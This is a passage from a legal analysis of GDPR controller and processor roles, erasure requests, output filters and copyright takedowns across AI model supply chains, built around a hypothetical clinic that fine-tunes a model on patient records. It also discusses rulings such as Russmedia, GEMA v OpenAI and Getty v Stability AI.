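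In the UK, the ICO goes further for closed models. It considers the developer unlikely to be a mere processor when a customer uses the model, and more likely to be a joint controller, because the developer's choices about training data, design and safeguards largely determine what happens to personal data at that stage. Technology companies objected that they have too little influence over how customers use their models, but the ICO kept its position. This reasoning is much weaker in the clinic example, where the developer published the weights and has no control over how the clinic runs them.

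### Why a contract label doesn't settle the role

Suppose the consultancy is described as a processor in its contract but is also allowed to use the clinic's records to improve a model it sells to others. Some companies told the ICO that a developer in this position should remain a processor, since customers also benefit from the improvement. The ICO rejected this argument. A company that uses data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, however it is described in its contract.

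IMY also looks first at what the parties do, then at what they call themselves. This is sensible because the patient didn't sign the contract and probably can't read it, and a large supplier could otherwise use the contract to avoid its duties. An industry body warned the ICO that the stronger party might push obligations onto the weaker one even under joint controllership. A technology company argued that joint controllership causes confusion and that clear contracts would work better.

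A controller needs a contract with each processor that sets out the processor's instructions. Joint controllers have to agree who does what, but their shares of responsibility needn't be equal. A contract can also be evidence of who actually made the decisions, if the companies followed it.

### What happens when the developer trained the model unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for using people's data in training, that can cause a problem for the deployer too. According to the EDPB, the consequences depend on whether the data is still in the model and who runs it.

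If the developer runs the model itself, an authority can order it to delete the data, and the developer can't keep using that data in its service. Authorities can also issue fines, temporarily limit the processing or order a company to erase part of a training dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, but only if that is proportionate. They may consider cost, technical feasibility and whether retraining would solve the problem. An order to retrain would therefore be easy to justify against the consultancy and much harder to justify against the developer, whose costs would be far higher.

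If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone deployed it, GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach doesn't affect the deployer. The developer's claim that the model is anonymous is not enough to establish this. Personal data that users type into the application is still subject to GDPR.

The hardest case is a model that still contains personal data and that another company deploys. Each company must then be able to show that its own use is lawful. The EDPB wants authorities to ask whether the deployer made an appropriate assessment of how the model came about. A deployer should be able to answer these questions:

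1. Where did the training data come from, and did any of it come from a data breach?
2. Has an authority or court found that the developer broke GDPR in making the model? If so, the deployer can't plead ignorance.
3. What risks does this deployment create for the people in the training data? The greater the risks, the more detailed the assessment should be.
4. If the deployer relies on legitimate interests, has it taken the unlawful training into account?

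An organisation can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data if the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. When weighing these interests, an authority can consider how serious the original breach was and whether the model has filters that the deployer can't get around. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB would let authorities consider this declaration but not treat it as conclusive.

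It is less clear how deeply a deployer must investigate. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warns in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that examining the original training would take considerable effort. Kammeradvokaten argues that if every deployer had to verify the developer's data collection for itself, nobody could use large language models in practice. Organisations that receive personal data from another controller normally have to make only limited checks on how it was obtained.

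The Danish lawyers' assessment is a useful example. A government agency, Økonomistyrelsen, had asked Microsoft questions based on the EDPB's opinion. The lawyers considered Microsoft's answers, read OpenAI's published account of how it filters personal data, and looked for rulings against the companies, finding only an Italian decision on ChatGPT. They also considered the planned use, which was office work and case handling by officials with no reason to look up people in the training data. But they admitted that the authorities knew little about a very large collection of personal data.

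They concluded that the use was lawful but carried some legal risk, and advised the authorities to follow new rulings and prepare a plan for giving up Copilot. Their client wanted to use the product, so they had some incentive to find the checks sufficient. Still, a customer probably could not have learned more without the developer's cooperation.

The clinic has less excuse for the data it supplied itself, because it knows where the patient records came from, while it may know little about the developer's training data. The records are also health data, so under GDPR the clinic needs one of a short list of exceptions as well as an ordinary legal basis. The EDPB left those exceptions out of its opinion, so following the four checks doesn't show that the clinic was entitled to fine-tune on its patients' records.

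### Whether a model repository is a controller

A model repository might host a model without training or using it. IMY finds that a supplier that only passes on someone else's application, and has no access to the customer's data, normally has no GDPR role in how the customer uses the application. This finding doesn't settle whether a repository is responsible for publishing weights that already contain personal data.

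CNIL's guidance on datasets suggests that whoever puts personal data online is responsible for publishing it, and whoever reuses the data is responsible for that use. By analogy, the developer would be responsible for uploading the weights and the clinic for using them, while the site hosting them would have no responsibility. The EU Court of Justice cast doubt on this in its December 2025 judgment in *Russmedia* (C-492/23).

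In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian classified advertising website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia took it down less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it. She sued, and the first court awarded her €7,000. A second court accepted Russmedia's defence that it was only a host, and a third referred the case to the Court of Justice.

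The court held that Russmedia, the site's operator, was a controller jointly with the person who posted the advertisement. Russmedia had not written the text, but it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, change and distribute them and pass them to partners. It also influenced the means of processing by deciding how to present and classify advertisements and by letting people post them anonymously.

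Under the ruling, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The court added that the operator couldn't avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for hosts.

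There is a reasonable case for applying this to model repositories. Like Russmedia, they organise what others upload, make it searchable and may earn money from the traffic. Many also let people publish under a pseudonym. The resemblance is closer if a repository's terms give it broad rights to reuse uploaded models for its own business.

A model repository differs substantially from Russmedia's site, though. Anyone could read the woman's name and number in the advertisement, but a repository can't open a file of weights and see whose data is inside. It would have to test each model for data about people it has never heard of. Russmedia's duty to guard against copying also makes little sense for a site whose purpose is to let people download copies. And if a model passes the EDPB's test for anonymity, or if Hamburg is right about language models, the repository isn't publishing personal data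 at all.

The comparison is most convincing for a model built around a named person, such as one that imitates someone's voice. The EDPB treats such a model as containing personal data by design, and the repository may be able to see whose data it is from the model's title or description. The comparison is much weaker for a general-purpose base model. A repository assessing its own position could start with its terms, because the court gave so much weight to the rights Russmedia had reserved for itself.

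### Roles in the clinic example

In this example, the clinic is in the EU, chose the records for fine-tuning and told the consultancy what the assistant was for. The consultancy and the cloud company use the data only as the clinic instructs.

| Use of personal data | Controller | Processor | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Developer | None | Another company choosing the data or the purpose |
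| Publishing the base weights | Developer, if they contain personal data | None | *Russmedia* might make the repository a joint controller |
| Fine-tuning on the clinic's records | Clinic | Consultancy | The consultancy using the records for its own product |
| Running the assistant for patients | Clinic | Cloud company | The cloud company using conversations for its own purposes |
| Keeping the retrieval store | Clinic | Cloud company, if it hosts the store | The cloud company using the documents for its own purposes |

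The clinic is therefore responsible for the operation date, although it may never have held the weights. It chose to use the records, and it can instruct the consultancy to train a new adapter and the cloud company to stop running the old one. The developer and the repository have no role in this part of the complaint, because the developer never received the records and the repository hosts only the base model.

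The diabetes guess is different because there may be no record of the patient's diabetes in any weights. But when the assistant tells a named patient that they have diabetes, that statement is personal data, whether or not it is true. Hamburg and the EDPB would agree on this. The clinic is the controller for what its assistant tells patients, so if the guess is wrong, the patient can ask the clinic to correct it. The clinic can't pass the request to the developer merely because the guess came from the base model.

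## Answering an erasure request that involves several companies

The patient should write to the clinic, which chose the records for fine-tuning. The clinic can't train a new adapter or install one on the cloud company's computers, so it mostly has to instruct other companies and check what they did before its own deadline to reply.

### Who writes to whom, and when

In this version the patient writes on 2 March, and the consultancy and the cloud company are only processors.

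| When | Message | Purpose | GDPR article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Patient to clinic | Requests erasure of the operation date and attaches the assistant's answers | 17(1) |
| Within days | Clinic to patient | Confirms receipt; asks for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts | 12(6) |
| Within days | Clinic to cloud company | Instructs it to block the date now and to search the retrieval store and backups | 28(3) |
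| Within days | Clinic to consultancy | Instructs it to delete the patient's file, train a new adapter and destroy the old one | 28(3) |
| By 2 April | Clinic to patient | Reports what it has done, refuses with reasons, or explains why it needs up to two more months | 12(3), 12(4) |
| After the erasure | Clinic to everyone who received the data | Tells them about the erasure | 19 |
| By 2 June, if extended | Clinic to patient | Gives the final reply | 12(3) |

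The one-month limit applies to the clinic, and a supplier's delay doesn't extend it. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), CNIL accepts that the amount of retraining can justify two extra months, provided the company tells the person. The clinic would struggle to justify the full extension for one adapter. The EDPB expects companies to settle their roles before they start using the data, and a clinic that waits for a request before asking who is responsible may spend much of the month finding out.

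A clinic usually knows its own patients, so it rarely needs a copy of a passport to confirm who is asking. The exact questions that produced the date are more useful. CNIL suggests that language model developers ask people for the prompts they think reveal memorised data. Whoever receives this material may use it only to handle the request, so the consultancy can't add it to its next training set.

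### Grounds for erasure and exceptions

The patient can demand erasure only on one of the grounds in Article 17(1). If the clinic relied on consent, the patient can withdraw it. If the clinic had no valid exception for using health data, its use was unlawful, which is itself a ground for erasure. If the clinic relied on legitimate interests, the patient can object under Article 21 for reasons connected with their own situation, and the clinic must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the negotiating position that EU member states agreed in October 2026 would apply the right to object to AI uses of personal data on any legal basis. This is not yet law.

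One exception in Article 17(3) allows a company to refuse to erase data that it has a legal obligation to keep, and national laws usually require clinics to keep medical records for years. The exception covers the patient's file in the clinic's records system, but not the adapter or the copy that the clinic sent to the consultancy, because no such law requires a clinic to train an assistant on its records. The clinic should give the patient a separate answer on each item.

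### Instructing the other companies

Under Article 28, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions and must help the controller answer requests. An instruction to "delete the patient's data" is too vague, since the consultancy could delete the training file and believe it had finished. The clinic's instruction should list the training file, the adapter by version number, any merged copy, the copies saved during training and the backups. If the consultancy rented computers from another firm, it has to pass the instruction on to that firm.

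The consultancy may already have deleted the clinic's records when its contract ended, as Article 28 normally requires unless the clinic asks for them back. If so, it has nothing to retrain on, but the clinic still has the originals and can send them again without this patient's file.

If the clinic and the consultancy had developed the assistant together as joint controllers, Article 26 would require them to agree which of them answers requests. Whatever they agreed, Article 26(3) would still let the patient exercise their rights against either one, so the consultancy couldn't refuse the letter on the grounds that answering requests was the clinic's job.

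Two further duties concern companies that already have the data. Under Article 19, the clinic must tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name the recipients if the patient asks. Article 17(2) applies when a controller has made data public. If the clinic had let the consultancy publish the fine-tuned weights, it would have to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers using them that the patient wants copies erased. CNIL recommends logging dataset downloads, which would make both duties easier to meet. It also considers it good practice to include a licence term that obliges re-users to carry out later erasures.

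### When the request reaches the wrong company

Patients can't be expected to know any of this, and many will write to whichever company's name they recognise.

If the letter goes to the consultancy or the cloud company, that company should forward it to the clinic at once and tell the patient it has done so. It shouldn't delete anything on its own initiative, because it may act only on the clinic's instructions.

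The developer, by contrast, is a controller for its own training data, so it must reply within a month about its own model, even if only to say that it holds nothing. CNIL allows an organisation to refuse a request when it isn't the controller concerned, but expects it to explain why. GDPR has no general rule obliging one independent controller to forward a request to another. A developer that can tell from the letter which clinic is involved should still name it, since that takes one sentence and may save the patient a month's wait.

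A developer can also reply that it can't identify the person in its model. Article 11 permits this reply if the developer can demonstrate that it's true, and CNIL doesn't require companies to retain identifying data just to answer such requests. But the developer must, where possible, let the person supply more information. CNIL recommends that the developer tell the person what information would help, and that developers of generative models have a procedure for testing the model with selected prompts. It is therefore a poor reply if the patient has enclosed prompts and nobody has tried them.

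According to CNIL, if the information came from a retrieval store that a third party added, the person must write to that third party. In January 2026, CNIL promised separate guidance on dividing responsibility between a model's provider and its deployer, which is the guidance that companies in a chain most need.

### What CNIL accepts as an adequate answer

CNIL treats retraining as the most effective response but accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosure against the cost and practicality of the remedy.

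In the first case, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that learned from many public sources and correctly describes what public figures do. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a company has trained a model for insurers on real claims, and a claimant discovers that the model reveals the financial settlement of their case. The company must in principle offer a solution. The clinic's case is much closer to the second, because its data is at least as sensitive and the computing for one pass over its records costs around $800 on the earlier estimate.

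A company doesn't have to retrain its model after every erasure request. CNIL lets it collect requests and retrain periodically, using a filter in the meantime if the next training run falls outside the time limit. Shrishak describes a similar policy for models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the weights. The developer deletes each person's record from its dataset immediately and replaces the model once enough requests have accumulated. Someone who asks just after a retraining run could wait a long time under either policy, so the reply should give a date.

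After retraining, the controller has to supply the new version to its users. CNIL suggests contracts that require them to use only a regularly updated version, and it wants companies to encourage earlier recipients to delete or replace their copies.

CNIL also says a company should tell the person whether it has understood the request as being about the training data, the model or both. If the person asks for a copy of their data, the company should share its test results, with examples of outputs. If it found nothing but can't rule out memorisation, it should tell them that.

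On these standards, the clinic could write to the patient along these lines:

> We used your file, among other data, to adapt the assistant, and it gave your correct operation date in six of 20 tests. On 20 March we replaced the adapter with one trained without your file. The new version did not give the date in any of 100 tests. We have destroyed the old adapter and deleted a copy of your file from the assistant's document store. We are keeping your medical record because the law requires it. The assistant may still guess at diagnoses, so we have stopped it from stating one that is not in your record.

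The last sentence deals with the diabetes guess, which the patient can ask the clinic to correct under Article 16. Shrishak treats correction as erasure followed by training on the correct data. That doesn't work for a guess, but CNIL accepts filters for correction as well as erasure.

### Whether an output filter is enough

Suppose the clinic had only added a filter and left the old adapter running. The best argument for accepting this is that the patient suffers harm when somebody reads the date, and nobody can read it by looking at the weights. If the cloud company keeps the weights secure and the filter never fails, the patient is almost as well protected as after retraining.

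EU lawmakers are considering a similar rule. CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, quotes the European Commission's proposal for sensitive data, which includes health data. A controller that finds such data in a training set or a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller would instead have to keep the data from being used in outputs or disclosed. According to IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, the safeguards would also have to prevent anyone from inferring the data, which a filter for exact dates cannot do.

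The member states' position keeps a version of this rule. KIberblick says the fallback is available when deletion is technically impossible, which sounds stricter than "disproportionate effort", though the final wording is still open to negotiation. Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor accept that developers can't always avoid collecting some sensitive data, and that both welcome an exception for it but ask for improvements to the text.

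Even if this becomes law, it is unlikely to help the clinic. The exception covers sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite precautions, but the clinic deliberately fine-tuned on health records.

The argument against filters is that Article 17 gives a right to the erasure of data, and a filter erases nothing. Storing personal data also counts as processing it. In addition, the filter protects the data only if every later company keeps it in place. If the clinic moves to another cloud company and takes the adapter but not the filter, the model can output the date again.

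Filters also miss things. The old adapter gave the date in about 30% of answers. If a filter blocks 99% of those answers, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times still has about a 26% chance of seeing the date. CNIL accepts a filter only if the controller shows that it is effective and that users can't get around it, and a single blocked answer doesn't show either.

Filtering by a list of names also creates a privacy risk, because the list is itself sensitive and a conspicuous gap in the answers can reveal who is on it. CNIL therefore prefers general rules, such as detecting and replacing all personal details where the application doesn't need to produce them. Retraining doesn't fully avoid this risk either. Shrishak notes that someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may be able to work out what the company deleted.

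Whether a filter is enough should depend mainly on what else the company could reasonably do. For the clinic, a filter is sensible for the few weeks until the new adapter is ready, but it is a bad permanent solution. If a closed model has memorised one person's details from the web, an authority would probably demand no more of its developer than a good filter, followed by deletion at the next full training run. If the developer of an open-weight model filters only its own service, every downloaded copy remains unprotected. CNIL says the provider must ensure that effective measures are in place, whether it or its users apply them, and should give deployers the means to apply them. That is hard once people have downloaded the weights, which is a strong reason to follow CNIL's main advice and anonymise the training data or the model beforehand.

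### How replies go wrong

Some failures are easy to miss because the company has done part of the work.

- The clinic deletes the patient's file but leaves the fine-tuned model running. Its records now look correct, and the assistant still gives the date.
- The consultancy trains a new adapter but keeps the old one as a backup. Months later an engineer restores it after a fault.
- The clinic refers the patient to the developer, which never received the records and can't identify the patient. The patient ends up with two refusals, and only the second is justified.
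- The company tests the patient's original question once, with the filter on, and reports that the model no longer holds the data.
- The company refuses because retraining costs too much, then closes the file for good. CNIL warns that advances in unlearning may oblige companies to grant requests that they can properly refuse today.
- The developer erases the data in a new version and tells nobody who runs the old one.

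A patient who suspects one of these failures should ask which adapter version the assistant now uses, when the consultancy trained it, and whether the old version still exists. A clinic that has carried out the erasure can answer in a few minutes.

### Complaints about false statements by ChatGPT

The best-known disputes involve OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT. Responsibility should be much easier to establish in these cases than in the clinic example, but the complaints have still taken years.

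In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure, who was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as he confirmed to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority first tried conciliation, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending that December.

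The second, more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the answer also correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle.

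OpenAI has since updated the model to correct the claim, but noyb is still asking the data protection authority to order the company to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. noyb doesn't ask for the base model to be retrained, so even a complete victory would not settle how much erasure Article 17 requires. The Irish DPC had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

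In these cases, it is also unclear whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The assistant's diabetes guess would clearly appear factual, so it would count as personal data under this test.

Under Article 58(2), European authorities can order a company to grant a person's request and notify anyone who received the data. They can also order it to erase data or, where proportionate, a whole model. They have hardly used these powers against the large chatbots. In November 2024 Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign, but did not order retraining. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other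 European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and noted that the Italian authority might still appeal.

Informal pressure has achieved more. In 2024, after the Irish Data Protection Commission went to court, X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Meta paused its training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, then resumed in May 2025 with better ways to object and with output filters. But both results mainly affected future training, so they do little for a person whose data is already in a model's weights.

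### Deletion in US law

California has settled by statute whether an AI model can contain personal information, a question on which European authorities still disagree. Since January 2025, under AB 1008, the state's privacy act has listed AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" among the forms in which personal information can exist, so a company can't defend itself there by arguing that a model contains only numbers.

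The right to delete is narrower than in Europe, however. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it doesn't clearly apply to what a developer copied from the web, and the act excludes much publicly available information. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. It must also tell its service providers and contractors to delete the information, along with third parties to whom it sold or shared it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The act doesn't specify whether a business must retrain a model. The word "capable" gives some support to a business that relies on a filter, because it can argue that the system as a whole can no longer output the information.

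This California law would probably not help the clinic's patient, because it exempts medical information that state and federal health privacy laws already cover. The federal law, HIPAA, lets patients ask for corrections to their records but gives them no general right to have the records deleted.

The strongest American precedents for deleting models come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it alleged had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that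 its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

Unlike GDPR erasure, these orders rest on the idea that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained or used improperly. The FTC had to show only that Everalbum had built its models with such data, not that the models still held anybody's face. This avoids the dispute about what weights contain, but the remedy is blunt and could require the developer in the clinic example to discard a model that cost about $120 million in computing to train.

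The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, is the most relevant when several companies are involved. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The order required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to instruct third parties to do the same. Without that last requirement, the order would not have covered copies held by Rite Aid's suppliers. But the FTC chooses its own cases, and a patient can't apply for such an order, whereas a European patient can send an erasure request to a clinic and expect an answer within a month.

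## Sending a takedown notice to the host of a model

The publisher in the clinic example could sue the developer for training on its book, but that would take years, and the weights would probably stay online in the meantime. A takedown notice to the model repository is much quicker. In the notice, the publisher tells the host that it is storing something unlawful and asks it to act.

Lawmakers wrote the main rules on these notices with songs, videos and posts in mind. The EU's rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, and the American ones are in section 512 of the copyright statute, added in 1998. Both laws give hosts similar protection from liability for what their users store, provided they act once they know about a problem.

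### A notice under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for a user is not liable for illegal information it doesn't know about. If it finds out, it keeps this immunity if it quickly removes the information or blocks access to it. A court can still order an immune host to end an infringement.

Article 16 requires every host, however small, to accept notices electronically. A complete notice contains:

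- an explanation of why the information is illegal
- its exact location, usually a web address
- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse material
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The host must confirm receipt of the notice, decide carefully and objectively, and tell the sender its decision and how to challenge it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't set a number of days for these steps.

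A notice counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This is easy to show for a pirated film but much harder for a file of weights, because courts disagree about whether weights can contain a copy of a book. A host that receives a well-documented notice about weights can therefore still argue that it didn't know of anything illegal.

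If the host removes a model or restricts access to it, Article 17 of the DSA entitles the uploader to a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the law or contract term the host relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. The uploader then has at least six months to complain to the host under Article 20. The DSA provides this complaint procedure instead of a formal counter-notice, and a publisher whose notice failed can use it too. Article 20 applies to online platforms, including public model repositories, unless they are small companies.

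A host that ignores a sound notice loses its immunity for that model, but the publisher must still prove that the host is liable. The host also has a separate duty to run a proper notice system, and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching it, even if the model turns out to be lawful.

The DSA covers every kind of illegal content, so the patient could also send a notice if the consultancy had published the fine-tuned weights. Under *Russmedia*, however, the repository's GDPR duties might not depend on receiving a notice. The security agency would have more difficulty because it would need to identify a law that makes the model's knowledge of biology illegal.

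### A notice under section 512

Section 512 covers only copyright. To qualify for immunity, a repository must register an agent to receive notices and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It loses the immunity if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The procedure is more rigid than the European one:

1. The publisher sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the book and the model, says where the model is and gives contact details. It must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and confirm that the notice is accurate. It must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that it may act for the copyright owner.
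2. The repository promptly takes the model down and tells the uploader.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The uploader must also accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
4. The repository forwards the counter-notice to the publisher. It restores the model 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the publisher has told it about a lawsuit to stop the infringement.

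A repository that follows these steps never has to decide who is right, and it has little reason to resist a notice. The uploader has more to lose, but a small European consultancy, for example, might let its model be removed rather than litigate in the United States. The law offers some protection against careless notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, and a federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal* that senders must consider fair use before sending a notice.

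A repository that ignores a notice loses its immunity, which could be expensive. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work. If a model had memorised 100 of a publisher's books and the publisher could prove infringement of every one, the maximum would be $15 million.

### Why a managed model service may have no immunity for outputs

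Both laws protect the storage of material that somebody else supplied. The cloud company in the clinic example stores such material, including the fine-tuned weights and perhaps the retrieval store. If the publisher's book is in the retrieval store as an ordinary document, an ordinary notice should work.

The cloud company's position changes when a patient asks a question and the model reproduces a page of the book from its weights. Section 512 protects hosts from claims over storage "at the direction of a user", which poorly describes this page, because the company's computers generated it and no user uploaded it.

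On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court applied the European rule to a similar situation, ruling for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against the American music generator Suno. Suno claimed to be an intermediary and blamed its users for the prompts they typed. According to Conventus Law, the court held that Article 6 covers only content that users store. It treated the songs as Suno's own information because Suno supplied both the model and the application and produced the songs itself in response to simple, open-ended prompts. Suno can appeal.

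It isn't clear how far this ruling extends. Suno had trained the model and offered it to the public, and the court stressed its influence through both training and infrastructure. The cloud company only supplies the infrastructure to run weights that the clinic chose, so it could reasonably argue that the clinic is responsible for the answers. The clinic could reply that it didn't train the base model either. Neither can safely rely on Article 6 for immunity, but losing that immunity doesn't in itself make a company the infringer.

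The judgment also leaves providers some room to contest liability. The court found direct infringement because the model had memorised the works and open-ended prompts were enough to reproduce them. If a work appears only when a user steers the model towards it, a court would have to look more closely at the provider's role.

Text that an assistant fetches from the web raises a related problem. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had used its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice to the EU Court of Justice isn't binding, concluded in November 2026 that retrieving and reusing press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

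### Whether weights are a copy of the book

A repository distributes a model's weights but usually doesn't generate output from them, so the publisher's takedown notice depends on whether the weights themselves are an unlawful copy. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave apparently opposite answers to that question within days of each other.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which both sides agreed OpenAI had used for training. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that very simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song, were enough to make the models reproduce the lyrics. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the models had memorised them.

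The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific, definable data inside the model. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's translation (2025), the court found that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. It made no difference that the model stored probabilities instead of ordinary text. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who had asked for them.

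The same chamber went further in the Suno case, where it accepted that a model can contain a copy without retaining every detail. It compared this to an MP3 file, which discards sounds that people can't hear. It also held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining can cover training but not works memorised in the model.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. To win, Getty had to show that the model was an "article" and an infringing copy, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this.

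The High Court accepted that an article can be intangible, which helped Getty, but found that the model was not an infringing copy. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

The two decisions do not contradict each other as directly as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests, because Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, Getty relied on a provision under which an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced specific lyrics nearly on request. An English court with similar evidence about a book might well distinguish *Getty*, although the judge's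 wording in that case was broad.

Neither decision is final. OpenAI decided to appeal, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing. Neither appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

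The EU Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon either. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses the trained model itself but advises the court not to answer the questions about training. He treats these questions as hypothetical because he found nothing to suggest that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional.

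Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that American courts have not decided the question. The two expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the leading cases, but he had no clients in the area when the article appeared, and the prediction does not simply favour those companies.

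Their evidence supports judging each book separately. Given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote a different story that included some of the right characters. On this approach, the publisher of Harry Potter would have a strong case against the repository and the publisher of *Sandman Slim* would have hardly any, though both complaints concern the same file.

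*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that recovering training data from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. The objection is reasonable where the tester supplies much of the text or needs thousands of attempts, but it is hard to maintain when a snippet is enough to make the model reproduce a whole novel. Failure to extract a book doesn't prove that the model contains no copy, as Lemley and Cooper acknowledge, because another prompt might succeed.

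### What each answer means for the publisher

The table assumes that the book is in the base weights and that the consultancy's fine-tuning didn't remove it.

| Company | If the weights are a copy of the book | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Distributes the book with every download; loses immunity if it ignores a sound notice | Can refuse the notice |
| Consultancy | Copied the book by downloading the model and again by delivering its derivative; has no hosting immunity | Is at risk only for passages that its own tests or demos produce |
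| Cloud company | Stores a copy for the clinic, with immunity until it knows | Is at risk only for the assistant's answers |
| Clinic | Offers patients a model that contains the book, so needs new weights | Can probably solve the problem with a filter |

If only the outputs can infringe, the clinic can resolve the complaint with a filter that reliably blocks the passages. But if the weights are a copy, the clinic would still be using an unlawful copy even with the filter.

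The consultancy is in the worst position on the Munich view because it has made and supplied copies of its own, even though it didn't choose the developer's training data. A repository can wait for a notice before acting, but the consultancy would need a licence or a copyright exception, or would have to try approximate unlearning and then show that the model no longer reproduces the book.

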